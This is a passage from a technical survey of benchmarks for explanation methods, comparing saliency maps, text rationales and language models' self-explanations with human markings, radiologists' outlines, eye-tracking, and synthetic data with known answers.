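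The argument is sound, but only for questions that can be answered from the marks. A mask records where people would point, which doesn't show whether someone who sees a heatmap catches more of the model's mistakes. Testing that requires new participants for each method. Mohseni and colleagues accept that their annotations may not carry over to other tasks or kinds of user. They also suggest using the masks to tune models, which could undermine the benchmark, because a model trained to match the masks would score well even if its explanations had not improved in any other way.

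### ERASER and the case for a second test

Before 2019, researchers working on explanations of text classifiers mostly used different datasets and metrics, so they could not easily compare results. DeYoung and colleagues built *ERASER* to fix this, following the example of GLUE, a shared set of language tasks that had driven rapid progress in the field. They converted seven existing datasets to one format. Researchers call the passages that annotators marked in these datasets rationales.

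| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment increased, decreased or did not change an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
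| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question is true | 303 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice common-sense question | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

Besides token-level F1 and average precision, *ERASER* has a metric for whole passages. It accepts partial matches with the human rationale, because one extra word rarely changes the meaning. A selected passage counts as a match if its IoU with any marked passage exceeds 0.5, and *ERASER* computes an F1 score from the matches.

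DeYoung and colleagues added comprehensiveness and sufficiency because agreement with people measures only plausibility. For methods that score every token, they removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the resulting drops in the model's predicted probability, to avoid relying on a single cut-off.

The two kinds of test gave nearly opposite rankings. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, attention weights and a simple gradient method. Attention weights are the numbers inside a network that set how much each token contributes to the network's summary of the text. They agreed best with people, with the highest average precision on five of the seven datasets, but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On film reviews, for instance, attention scored 0.417 on average precision and 0.129 on comprehensiveness,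 while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187.

LIME has some advantage in the second test because LIME and comprehensiveness both rely on removing words. That does not explain why the gradient method, which removes nothing, also beat attention on every dataset. The results are good evidence that a method can look right to people while missing much of what the model relies on. DeYoung and colleagues did not pick an overall winner, and they call their ranking page a "results board" because they did not want to privilege any one metric.

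Some of the rationales also reflect the annotators' instructions. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence if the second followed from it, but were allowed to mark words only in the second if the two were unrelated. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) notes that the instructions led people to leave out words that the two sentences share, which makes some of the annotations unconvincing. A model may well need the shared words to tell that two sentences describe the same scene, but a method that highlights them loses points.

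*ERASER*'s models are now old, but its metrics are still standard. For example, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses two of them, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to study explanations of legal classifiers.

### Saliency-Bench and eight sets of images

A benchmark with one kind of photograph cannot show whether a ranking of methods holds for other kinds of images. Zhang and colleagues released Saliency-Bench in 2023 and revised it in 2025. It provides eight datasets and shared code for loading the data and computing the scores. The team trained two networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, separately for each dataset and ran six methods on them: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM), RISE, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion (which covers one part of the image at a time) and Input × Gradient (which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient).

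The table gives the results for ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Annotation | Highest IoU | Lowest IoU | Highest pointing game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Regions chosen by annotators | Integrated Gradients, 0.344 | Occlusion, 0.130 | RISE, 0.331 |
| Natural or urban scene | Regions chosen by annotators | RISE, 0.543 | Grad-CAM++, 0.363 | Grad-CAM, 0.478 |
| Lung nodules | Radiologists' markings | Occlusion, 0.150 | Grad-CAM, 0.097 | Occlusion, 0.290 |
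| Pancreatic tumours | Tumour outlines | RISE, 0.115 | Grad-CAM, 0.062 | RISE, 0.245 |
| Security X-rays | Boxes around banned items | Occlusion, 0.167 | Grad-CAM, 0.124 | Grad-CAM, 0.698 |
| Pets | Outline of the animal | RISE, 0.186 | Grad-CAM, 0.156 | RISE, 0.374 |
| Actions | Outline of the foreground | RISE, 0.441 | Grad-CAM, 0.401 | RISE, 0.430 |
| Objects | Outline of the object | RISE, 0.543 | Grad-CAM, 0.496 | Integrated Gradients, 0.330 |

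The ranking by IoU is fairly consistent across datasets. RISE comes first on five datasets and Grad-CAM last on six, and both counts are the same with VGG-19, though not always on the same datasets. The ranking is much less consistent across metrics. On the security X-rays, Grad-CAM has the lowest IoU but the highest pointing game score. This would happen if its maps peaked in the right place but highlighted a region of the wrong size, and the region's size depends on the threshold as well as the method.

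Zhang and colleagues write that Grad-CAM tends to do better than the other methods on the lung and pancreas images, but in their own figures it has the lowest IoU on both, with both networks. They also call RISE and Grad-CAM the most reliable methods overall, which the figures support only for RISE.

Several of the differences between methods are too small to mean much. On the object photographs, all six methods score between 0.496 and 0.543 with ResNet-18, and the results have no confidence intervals. The pancreas test set has about 54 images, so RISE's lead over Occlusion in the pointing game there, 0.245 to 0.239, is less than one image. The comparison also lacks a trivial baseline, such as a map that highlights the entire picture. The IoU of that map would equal the object's share of the picture, which could be large where objects fill the frame.

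For the pets, actions and objects, Zhang and colleagues use outlines in place of human explanations, so no one was asked which parts mattered. People did mark the images in the gender dataset, but their judgments about what shows that someone is a woman depend partly on stereotypes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these annotations may be biased.

They also scored the attention maps of a vision transformer and credited its attention mechanism with better results. But this comparison changed the type of network as well as the explanation method, and the results were not always better. On the action photographs, the transformer's IoU was 0.335, lower than that of every method on ResNet-18.

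### Language models' own explanations

Researchers can ask a language model to pick out the words that support its answer, then score this self-explanation against human rationales like any other selection of words. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) did this with four openly available models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They preferred it to F1 because F1 rises with the share of words selected, even if the selection is random.

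Agreement depended heavily on the task. It was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for short English sentences from film reviews. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for news articles about forced labour, and was higher for signs with obvious keywords, such as excessive overtime, than for "abuse of vulnerability". It was between 0.12 and 0.24 for climate claims, but the human annotators' agreement with one another on these averaged only 0.36, which limits how high a model could be expected to score.

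Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness on the film reviews and news articles by masking words and measuring how far the model's preference for its answer fell. At first, masking the words from self-explanations lowered this preference more than masking the words ranked highest by two gradient-based methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and Gradient × Input. The gradient-based methods often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker at the start of the text, which matters to the model's processing but gives a reader little information.

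But the comparison gives the self-explanations an advantage. A self-explanation is an unordered set of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered the words by how much masking them reduced the model's preference, which is what the test measures. The gradient-based methods had to use their own order. When Brandl and Eberle masked the self-explanation's words in random order instead, the effect was weaker and the sharp early drop disappeared. The result shows that self-explanations contain words that matter to the model, but not that the model can rank words by importance better than a gradient-based method.

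*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion on faithfulness. On three annotated datasets, self-explanations were less faithful than explanations based on attention or gradients, and they did not always agree better with people. Fine-tuning the models to classify more accurately did not bring their self-explanations closer to the human rationales. The two studies used different models, datasets and procedures, so it is hard to say why their results differ, but the ordering step gives some reason to doubt the more favourable result.

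Recent work on smaller text classifiers has not produced a stable ranking either. In *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software package for such comparisons, SHAP agreed best with human rationales on film reviews, while DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on an input with its activity on a neutral reference input. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compared four methods on HateXplain, a set of social media posts. Attention agreed best with people, with an IoU of 0.38 and a token-level F1 of 0.60. Plausibility varied with the dataset and with the rule for selecting words from the scores.

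People often disagree about which words to mark in these posts, so an IoU of 0.38 is better than it sounds. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the marks of HateXplain's own annotators overlapped with an average IoU of about 0.35. Researchers usually keep only the words that most annotators marked, which discards the disagreement. Muscato and colleagues also trained models on graded rationales, which are much like the graded masks for photographs, and on all the words that any annotator marked.

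They scored the models' attention weights with metrics that need a definite selection of words and with metrics that use the full range of scores. The type of metric could change which model scored higher. A model trained on the union of the marks beat the original HateXplain model by 0.495 to 0.120 on passage-level F1, but lost by 0.239 to 0.626 on average precision. Across all the models, the correlations between the two types of metric on HateXplain ranged from negative to moderately positive. This experiment compares differently trained models rather than explanation methods, but anyone comparing methods on the same posts would also have to choose between the two types of metric.

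Some newer test sets start with rationales written by a language model instead of human marks. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model wrote the rationales for two datasets, and two people checked a subset. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.84 for film reviews and 0.64 for judgements of grammar. These figures may overstate agreement, because two people who check the same suggestion are likely to agree more than two people who each start with an unmarked text. A language model's explanations could also score well against such rationales only because another language model wrote them.

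## Comparisons against radiologists' markings on chest X-rays

Radiologists outline where they see disease on chest X-rays, so a heatmap's agreement with those outlines still measures plausibility. Even radiologists often disagree about where a disease begins and ends.

### Seven methods and two groups of radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on the same images (*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, 2022). They trained networks on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled with the findings in each image but not their locations. The test set contained 668 further X-rays from 500 patients and covered ten findings, including lung and heart diseases and "support devices" such as pacemakers and tubes.

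Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined every finding, and their outlines served as the annotation. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and also marked the single most representative point of each. Saporta and colleagues scored these three radiologists' markings with the same two metrics they used for the heatmaps, mean IoU and hit rate. For the hit rate, they used the radiologist's point in place of the heatmap's highest-valued pixel.

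The team applied Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients to three network architectures (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4). They applied the other four methods (Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Occlusion) only to DenseNet121. They blurred the grainier maps before computing IoU to make the comparison fairer, and tuned the amount of blur on validation images. They also averaged the heatmaps over an ensemble of networks. A single network had a lower IoU than the ensemble on all ten findings, so the published scores are somewhat better than a hospital running one network should expect.

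Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) lists the radiologists' hit rates for each finding. The approximate Grad-CAM rates below follow from the percentage gaps that Saporta and colleagues measured.

| | Grad-CAM's IoU relative to the radiologists' | Radiologists' hit rate | Grad-CAM's hit rate |
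|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten findings | 24.0% lower | 0.814 | about 0.57 (29.4% lower) |
| Lung lesion | 76.2% lower | 0.850 | about 0.29 (65.9% lower) |
| Consolidation | 128.1% higher | 0.510 | no significant difference |

Lung lesions are often small and distinct, while consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, tends to have vague edges. Grad-CAM also had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

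### Small findings, irregular shapes and confidence

Saporta and colleagues tested how the size and shape of a finding affected the scores. Grad-CAM's IoU was higher for larger findings and lower for those that were elongated or filled little of the smallest rectangle around them. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was also wider for small, elongated and irregular findings, so Grad-CAM had more trouble with them than the radiologists did.

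The likely cause is Grad-CAM's coarse grid. The X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so one cell covered roughly 140 pixels in each direction. A highlighted region r times as large as the annotation cannot have an IoU above 1/r, even if it contains the whole finding. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this size ratio on another set of chest X-rays, using boxes instead of outlines. The median Grad-CAM box was 2.80 times as large as the radiologist's, which caps IoU at 0.36. For CAM, the ratio was 5.92 and the cap was 0.17.

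Grad-CAM's IoU also rose with the network's confidence for every finding. The rank correlation over 2,365 cases was 0.285. Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction. But the scoring produced some of this correlation, because they blanked the heatmap whenever the network's probability fell below a chosen level, and a blank heatmap has an IoU of 0 with any outline. In the hit-rate analysis, which did not use blanking, localisation improved with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

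### What the radiologists' scores add

Ranking only the methods would show that Grad-CAM beats Integrated Gradients, but not whether Grad-CAM is any good. The radiologists' scores help to judge that, and they differ by finding. A hit rate of 0.5 is about as good as a radiologist's on consolidation, but would be poor on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), where radiologists scored 0.972.

The reference scores come from a second group of radiologists, though, and methods can exceed them. The three radiologists in this group trained in Vietnam, and Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists in different places learn to recognise diseases differently. Their highest mean IoU on any finding was only 0.720, for cardiomegaly. On atelectasis they had a hit rate of 0.870 but a lower IoU than Grad-CAM, which suggests that they located the problem but drew its edges differently from the first group.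 IoU alone can therefore make radiologists look worse than they are, and Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both metrics.

The radiologists also had an easier task in one respect, because they knew which findings each X-ray contained and only had to locate them. For a fair comparison, the main scores exclude X-rays without the finding, so heatmaps did not lose points for the network's false positives.

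### Why a low score is ambiguous

Support devices were among the findings the network detected best, with an AUROC of 0.969. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that every X-ray with the finding ranks above every X-ray without it. Yet Grad-CAM's hit rate on support devices was 0.355, compared with 0.933 for the radiologists. The network may have been relying on something else that very ill patients' X-rays have in common. Or it may have been using the tubes and wires, which Grad-CAM's coarse map can easily miss because they are thin.

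The fault may be in the network, the heatmap or both, and Saporta and colleagues point out that the test cannot show which. A faulty network needs to be replaced, whereas a faulty heatmap needs a new explanation method. A hospital that relied on the score alone might reject a sound network. Saporta and colleagues conclude that heatmaps should not be used to judge whether a network localises disease well.

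Running every method on one network removes some of the ambiguity. It still doesn't show which method is more faithful, because a faithful heatmap can miss the annotation, as with the husky in the snow.

Networks take shortcuts on X-rays too. Wienholt and colleagues tried four explanation methods on an X-ray that a network had wrongly labelled as showing a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. All four highlighted a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat the condition, so a network can use the tube as a shortcut to the label. In a patient who did have a pneumothorax, a heatmap that highlighted the tube could miss the radiologist's outline and still correctly show what the network used.

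The regions a network uses can differ from the radiologists' outline even if the network relies on no shortcut. For cardiomegaly, radiologists mark the whole heart, but a network may need only the edges that show the heart's width.

### Later tests on the same outlines

Saporta and colleagues released their annotations as the CheXlocalize dataset. Stanford AIMI, the research centre that hosts it, lists outlines for 234 validation X-rays and the 668 test X-rays, plus the reference group's outlines and points for the test set. Other researchers can tune thresholds on the validation images and compare a new method with radiologists without recruiting any. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), for example, uses the radiologists' and Grad-CAM's hit rates as reference points for language models that also accept images and have to locate nine of the findings.

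Wienholt and colleagues used the official scoring code to test MedicalPatchNet, a network with a built-in explanation. It cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores. This shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the output, but not what the network responded to within the patch. They compared its maps with those from three explanation methods applied to EfficientNetV2-S, an ordinary network with the same underlying architecture. The two networks classified about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.908 on the ten findings.

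| Explanation | Hit rate | IoU, correctly detected findings only | IoU, with false alarms and misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet, raw patch scores | 0.485 | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled by the network's probability | 0.471 | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.227 | 0.052 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.303 | 0.215 | 0.049 |

MedicalPatchNet has the highest hit rate but the lowest IoU on correctly detected findings. Wienholt and colleagues prefer the last column because it also penalises maps that highlight something when the finding is absent. But a false alarm has an IoU of 0 wherever the map points, so that column depends heavily on how often a map is blank when it should be, and therefore measures detection as much as localisation.

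The comparison also changes both the network and the explanation method, which is unavoidable when the explanation is built into the network. MedicalPatchNet cannot combine evidence from distant patches, so it may actually rely on different regions than EfficientNetV2-S does. Its higher hit rate is a result for the network and explanation together, and doesn't show that Grad-CAM misrepresented EfficientNetV2-S.

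On the same X-rays, Grad-CAM's hit rate was much lower here than in the original study (0.376 against about 0.57). A more controlled comparison suggests that the choice of network can account for a gap this large. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the same X-rays from another hospital and tested them on 520 CheXlocalize findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, while the radiologists scored 0.888 on the same findings.

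Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether heatmaps can be used to detect wrong predictions. For each positive prediction, they divided the share of the heatmap's importance that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image. They measured how well this ratio separated correct predictions from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For DenseNet-121, the ratio scored 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. The network's confidence scored higher in both settings, at 0.646 and 0.685. Adding the ratio to an error detector based on confidence never helped noticeably, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet-121 detector slightly worse.

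This is good evidence against using the ratio as an automatic alarm, but the ratio is crude. Nearly all of DenseNet-121's heatmaps were concentrated on the chest, whether the prediction was right or wrong. A heatmap concentrated on the chest can still highlight the wrong lung, which a radiologist might notice.

CheXlocalize's human scores show how far a method is from expert performance, but not how much of the method's score comes from the typical position of a disease. Qiu tested this by moving each heatmap's box to a shifted, random or central position while keeping its size the same. CAM and Grad-CAM scored higher than the strongest of these controls on only two of eight CheXlocalize findings, while radiologists did so on four to seven. On the other dataset, a fixed box scored perfectly on cardiomegaly, since the heart is always in about the same place.

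Results for a single finding can be more encouraging. In *AtomEx* (2026), four methods for explaining a vision transformer, including Grad-CAM, had IoUs of 0.21 to 0.25 on pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), 2.5 to 3 times the score of a centred box. But a centred box is a weak baseline here, because the fluid usually collects at the bottom of the lungs.

*AtomEx* also shows that a method can score low because it isn't working as intended. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly, but the method is meant to distribute all of the network's output across the pixels, and a check showed that only 48% of the output for effusion reached them. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the method itself.

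### Eye movements as the annotation

Eye-tracking records where radiologists look while they work, which gives a different reference from the outlines they draw deliberately to mark a finding. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used recordings of five radiologists who each dictated reports on the same 91 chest X-rays. They turned each recording into a map with the highest values where the radiologist had looked longest.

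Agreement between experts was measured by comparing each radiologist's map with the average map of the other four, which gave a mean correlation of 0.632. A plain outline of the lung area, with no information about disease, had a correlation of 0.637. Radiologists search both lungs in full whatever they find there, so most of their agreement reflects the layout of the chest. The best Grad-CAM map had a correlation of only 0.437.

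Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues corrected for this shared habit by subtracting a map's correlation with the average gaze over all X-rays:

Corrected score = correlation with gaze on this X-ray − correlation with average gaze

After the correction, the lung outline's score fell to −0.187. The radiologists scored 0.028, and Grad-CAM, on a network with a built-in attention mechanism, scored 0.029. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does. This is true by this metric, but mainly because the radiologists barely agreed with one another after the correction. On a second corrected metric, where 0.5 is chance, the radiologists were ahead by 0.558 to 0.529.

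Agreement was also higher on abnormal X-rays, where the radiologists' corrected correlation was 0.048, than on normal ones, where it was −0.056. Only 17 of the 91 X-rays were normal, however.

The winning Grad-CAM map combined the maps for all 14 labels with equal weight, including labels for diseases the patient did not have, so it did not explain any single prediction. Such a map suits a comparison with gaze, because a radiologist has to check for diseases that turn out to be absent. A heatmap that precisely marked a small effusion would match an outline well and a gaze map badly, but the bad match would not make it less faithful to the model.

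*GazeSearch* (Pham, 2025) reduces this mismatch by refining existing recordings so that each sequence of eye movements corresponds to the search for one finding. This makes the recordings more comparable to a heatmap for a single label, though they still include the places a radiologist looked before finding the disease.

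## Comparisons on artificial data with a known answer

When a heatmap doesn't match a radiologist's outline, the network, the heatmap or the outline may be wrong. Artificial data removes part of this uncertainty because its designers write the program that generates and labels each example, so they know which features determine the label without relying on annotators. They can also keep out shortcuts such as the source tags on the horse photographs. But they can't control what a network learns from the examples, and this causes most of the disagreement about these benchmarks.

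### Questions about generated scenes

Arras and colleagues built their test set, CLEVR-XAI, with a program that renders simple solid shapes on a grey surface and writes questions about them. The set has 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 objects in random positions. The objects vary in shape, size, material and colour, and some partly hide others. A network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers.

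Each artificial image contains several objects that stand out equally, and the relevant one depends on the question. A method therefore can't score well just by highlighting whatever stands out, as it can in a photograph of a single animal. The background is the same plain surface in every image, so it gives no clue to the answer.

Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns one object, whose pixels form the annotation. The 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparison and position, and have no single correct set of relevant objects. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks per question. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the narrowest mask covers only the cube. Wider masks add the objects selected in the intermediate steps of answering the question, and the widest covers every object in the scene.

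They applied ten methods to one trained network, which answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. They scored explanations only for questions the network answered correctly, and left out complex questions that involved counting, on which the network made more mistakes. The table gives average scores. Excitation Backprop has its own row, although it is one setting of layer-wise relevance propagation.

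| Method | Mass accuracy, simple questions | Rank accuracy, simple questions | Mass accuracy, complex questions (narrowest mask) | Mass accuracy, simple questions (all objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
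| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The methods rank in much the same order for simple and complex questions, but the order depends partly on the size of the objects. Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to fit small objects, but for targets of more than 1,000 pixels in 128-by-128 images, its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, which equals the plain gradient's score on the same targets.

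The other choice is how to tune each method. As with the merging of colour channels, Arras and colleagues reported the best of several versions of each method, so the ranking compares the methods at their best. They used the same questions to choose the versions and to score them. Integrated Gradients needs a reference image that stands for "no information". Its mass accuracy is 0.71 with the average colour of the training images as the reference, but 0.27 with the black image its inventors used. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would be at least 0.10 lower at its inventors' recommended settings.

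The results contradict several earlier comparisons. In one, researchers scrambled a network's weights and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed that test, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. In another, ROAR, researchers retrained a network without the highlighted pixels, and Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random importance scores. Arras and colleagues object to both tests because they examine an altered network.

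The objection is weaker against the scrambling test, since a heatmap that stays much the same after scrambling cannot depend much on what the network learned. But Guided Backpropagation put 58% of its importance on the target and 72% on objects of any kind. A method that only traced edges would have spread importance over all the objects, so these maps must depend on the question. The two tests used different networks, so both results may be correct.

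A more basic doubt is whether the network uses only the target. Integrated Gradients put 97% of its importance on objects but 71% on the target, and the benchmark counts the difference as error. But this network compares pairs of locations, so it may need information from other objects to identify the tiny cyan sphere. Arras and colleagues tested their assumption on questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. Because the scores barely changed (from 0.85 to 0.87 for layer-wise relevance propagation), they concluded that the network mainly uses the target for every type of question. This is weak support, because the check relies on the heatmaps that the benchmark is meant to test.

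### Shapes in noise

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform for running such comparisons continuously. A researcher downloads training images and a trained network, then uploads the code of an explanation method. The platform runs the code on private test images and adds the scores to a public ranking. Every method is tested with the same network, images and formulas, and nobody can tune a method on the test answers, which did happen with CLEVR-XAI.

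The main experiments behind the platform come from Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*. They generated images of 64 by 64 pixels containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- a T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner, added to the background;
- the same shapes multiplied with the background, which makes the task non-linear;
- a T or an L anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations;
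- both shapes in every image, each lighter or darker than the background, with a label that depends on whether they match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels resemble one another, and photographs. The annotation consists of the pixels of the shapes. Besides mass accuracy and an equivalent of rank accuracy, Clark and colleagues used a score based on the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to move the heatmap's importance onto the shape:

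Score = 1 − (cost of moving the importance onto the shape / largest distance between two pixels)

A heatmap that misses the shape by a few pixels loses little, while one that highlights the opposite corner loses a lot.

The comparison covered 16 methods, mostly with default settings, on a linear model and two kinds of neural network. The baselines were random values, the image itself and the Sobel and Laplace edge filters. Popular methods often did not score significantly better than these baselines. With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter outscored nearly every method on the tasks with moving shapes and with two shapes. No method was best overall, and networks that classified about equally well could produce very different heatmaps.

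The moving shapes were unusually easy to see because the networks needed a strong signal to learn that task. Clark and colleagues warn against overinterpreting those results, since an edge filter is a stronger competitor there than it would be in ordinary photographs. Even so, only the explanation methods had access to the network.

Most methods scored lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, features that are unrelated to the label but help a model remove noise from other features. In a photograph, for example, a network might use part of the background to estimate how bright the light was and correct the appearance of an object. Whether a method should score lower for highlighting such a feature depends on how "the known answer" is defined.

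### Two meanings of ground truth

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that are responsible for the label in the data from the features that influence the model's output. A benchmark can annotate either the first set (here called data-based annotation) or the second (model-based annotation). EXACT uses data-based annotations, while Miró-Nicolau and colleagues prefer model-based ones.

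The two can conflict even in a tiny model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider a label that is either +1 or −1 and two measured features:

x1 = label + noise

x2 = the same noise

| Label | Noise | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
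| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

x2 does not depend on the label, so it cannot predict the label on its own. The sign of x1 is often misleading because the noise can outweigh the label. But x1 − x2 gives the label exactly, so the best model uses both features.

In the first row, setting only x1 to zero lowers the output from 1 to −3, and setting only x2 to zero raises it from 1 to 4. A faithful explanation might therefore give x1 an importance of 4 and x2 an importance of 3, the sizes of these changes. The data-based annotation contains only x1, so this explanation has a mass accuracy of 4/7, or 0.57. An explanation that leaves out x2 gets a perfect score of 1, although it describes a different model.

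A suppressor's weight can even be larger in magnitude than that of the informative feature. If the two features share only part of their noise, with correlation c and noise levels s1 and s2, the best model's weight on x2 is −c × s1 / s2 times its weight on x1. With c = 0.9, s1 = 3 and s2 = 1, this ratio is −2.7.

Wilming and colleagues worked out that the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all credit x2 in this setting, as do deletion tests, because removing x2 makes the predictions worse. They also found that a few methods, which use statistics of the training data as well as the model, give x2 exactly zero. One of these, the activation pattern, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the table the output equals the label, which is unrelated to the noise, so the covariance for x2 is zero.

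Wilming and colleagues favor the data-based annotation because, they argue, people who are told that a feature is "important" usually assume it is related to the outcome. A pathologist who sees a heatmap highlight irrelevant tissue, for example, might conclude that the tissue is a sign of disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables (2021)* therefore defines importance as a statistical dependence between a feature and the label, which researchers can check objectively.

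Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe how the model produces its output, even when the model relies on something undesirable. If the instrument that records x2 fails and returns zero, the model wrongly outputs −1 for the third row. People who maintain the model could not anticipate this error from an explanation that omitted x2.

The data-based definition also has trouble with features that matter only in combination. In the task with two shapes, the T is light and dark equally often in both classes, so the T alone is as uninformative about the label as x2. XAI-TRIS still counts the T as important because the designers built the label from it.

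The model-based annotation is the better choice for judging whether a method explains a model, although a scientist looking for signs of a disease has good reason to want x2 left out. A low score in EXACT is therefore not enough to call a method unfaithful. The choice of annotation also affects which methods researchers develop. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* tuned its method on images of this kind to assign less importance to pixels outside the shapes, which makes the explanations more faithful only if the network ignores those pixels.

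### What high accuracy proves

Many studies treat high accuracy as evidence that a model uses the planted feature, reasoning that it could not predict the label well otherwise, since only that feature determines the label. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on busy cartoon backgrounds, with the same range of backgrounds for every shape. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy on new images, and they concluded that any importance an explanation gave to the background was an error.

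Accuracy supports part of this conclusion, because a network cannot reach 99% on new images without using the shapes in some way. But it may need only a corner to recognise a triangle, and it may also use the background, since a shape's edge is visible only by contrast with its surroundings.

With suppressors, high accuracy can even be evidence against the inference. In the example of x1 and x2, a model reaches perfect accuracy only if it uses the suppressor, x2. Something similar probably happened on the simplest task in XAI-TRIS, where the linear model was 89.7% accurate with independent noise and 100% accurate with smoothed noise, although the signal was weaker in the smoothed images. The model could probably estimate the smoothed noise from the surrounding pixels and subtract it. According to the description of *EXACT*, the benchmark ideally requires models that do not use suppressors,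 but models in practice do use them.

Correct predictions are even weaker evidence that a network has learned the known rule when the data is small. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) generated loan decisions from an equation with three inputs: employment, credit score and debt. They scored LIME's explanations against the equation, using only cases that the network predicted correctly. But the network trained on all 54 loan cases, so it could have reached its 100% accuracy by memorising them, without learning anything like the equation.

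Some recent work still bases the annotation only on the rules that generated the data. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation (2026)* compares two methods on 100 artificial shopping records and marks as relevant the features that those rules use. The annotation would be the same for any model, including one that ignored those features.

### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

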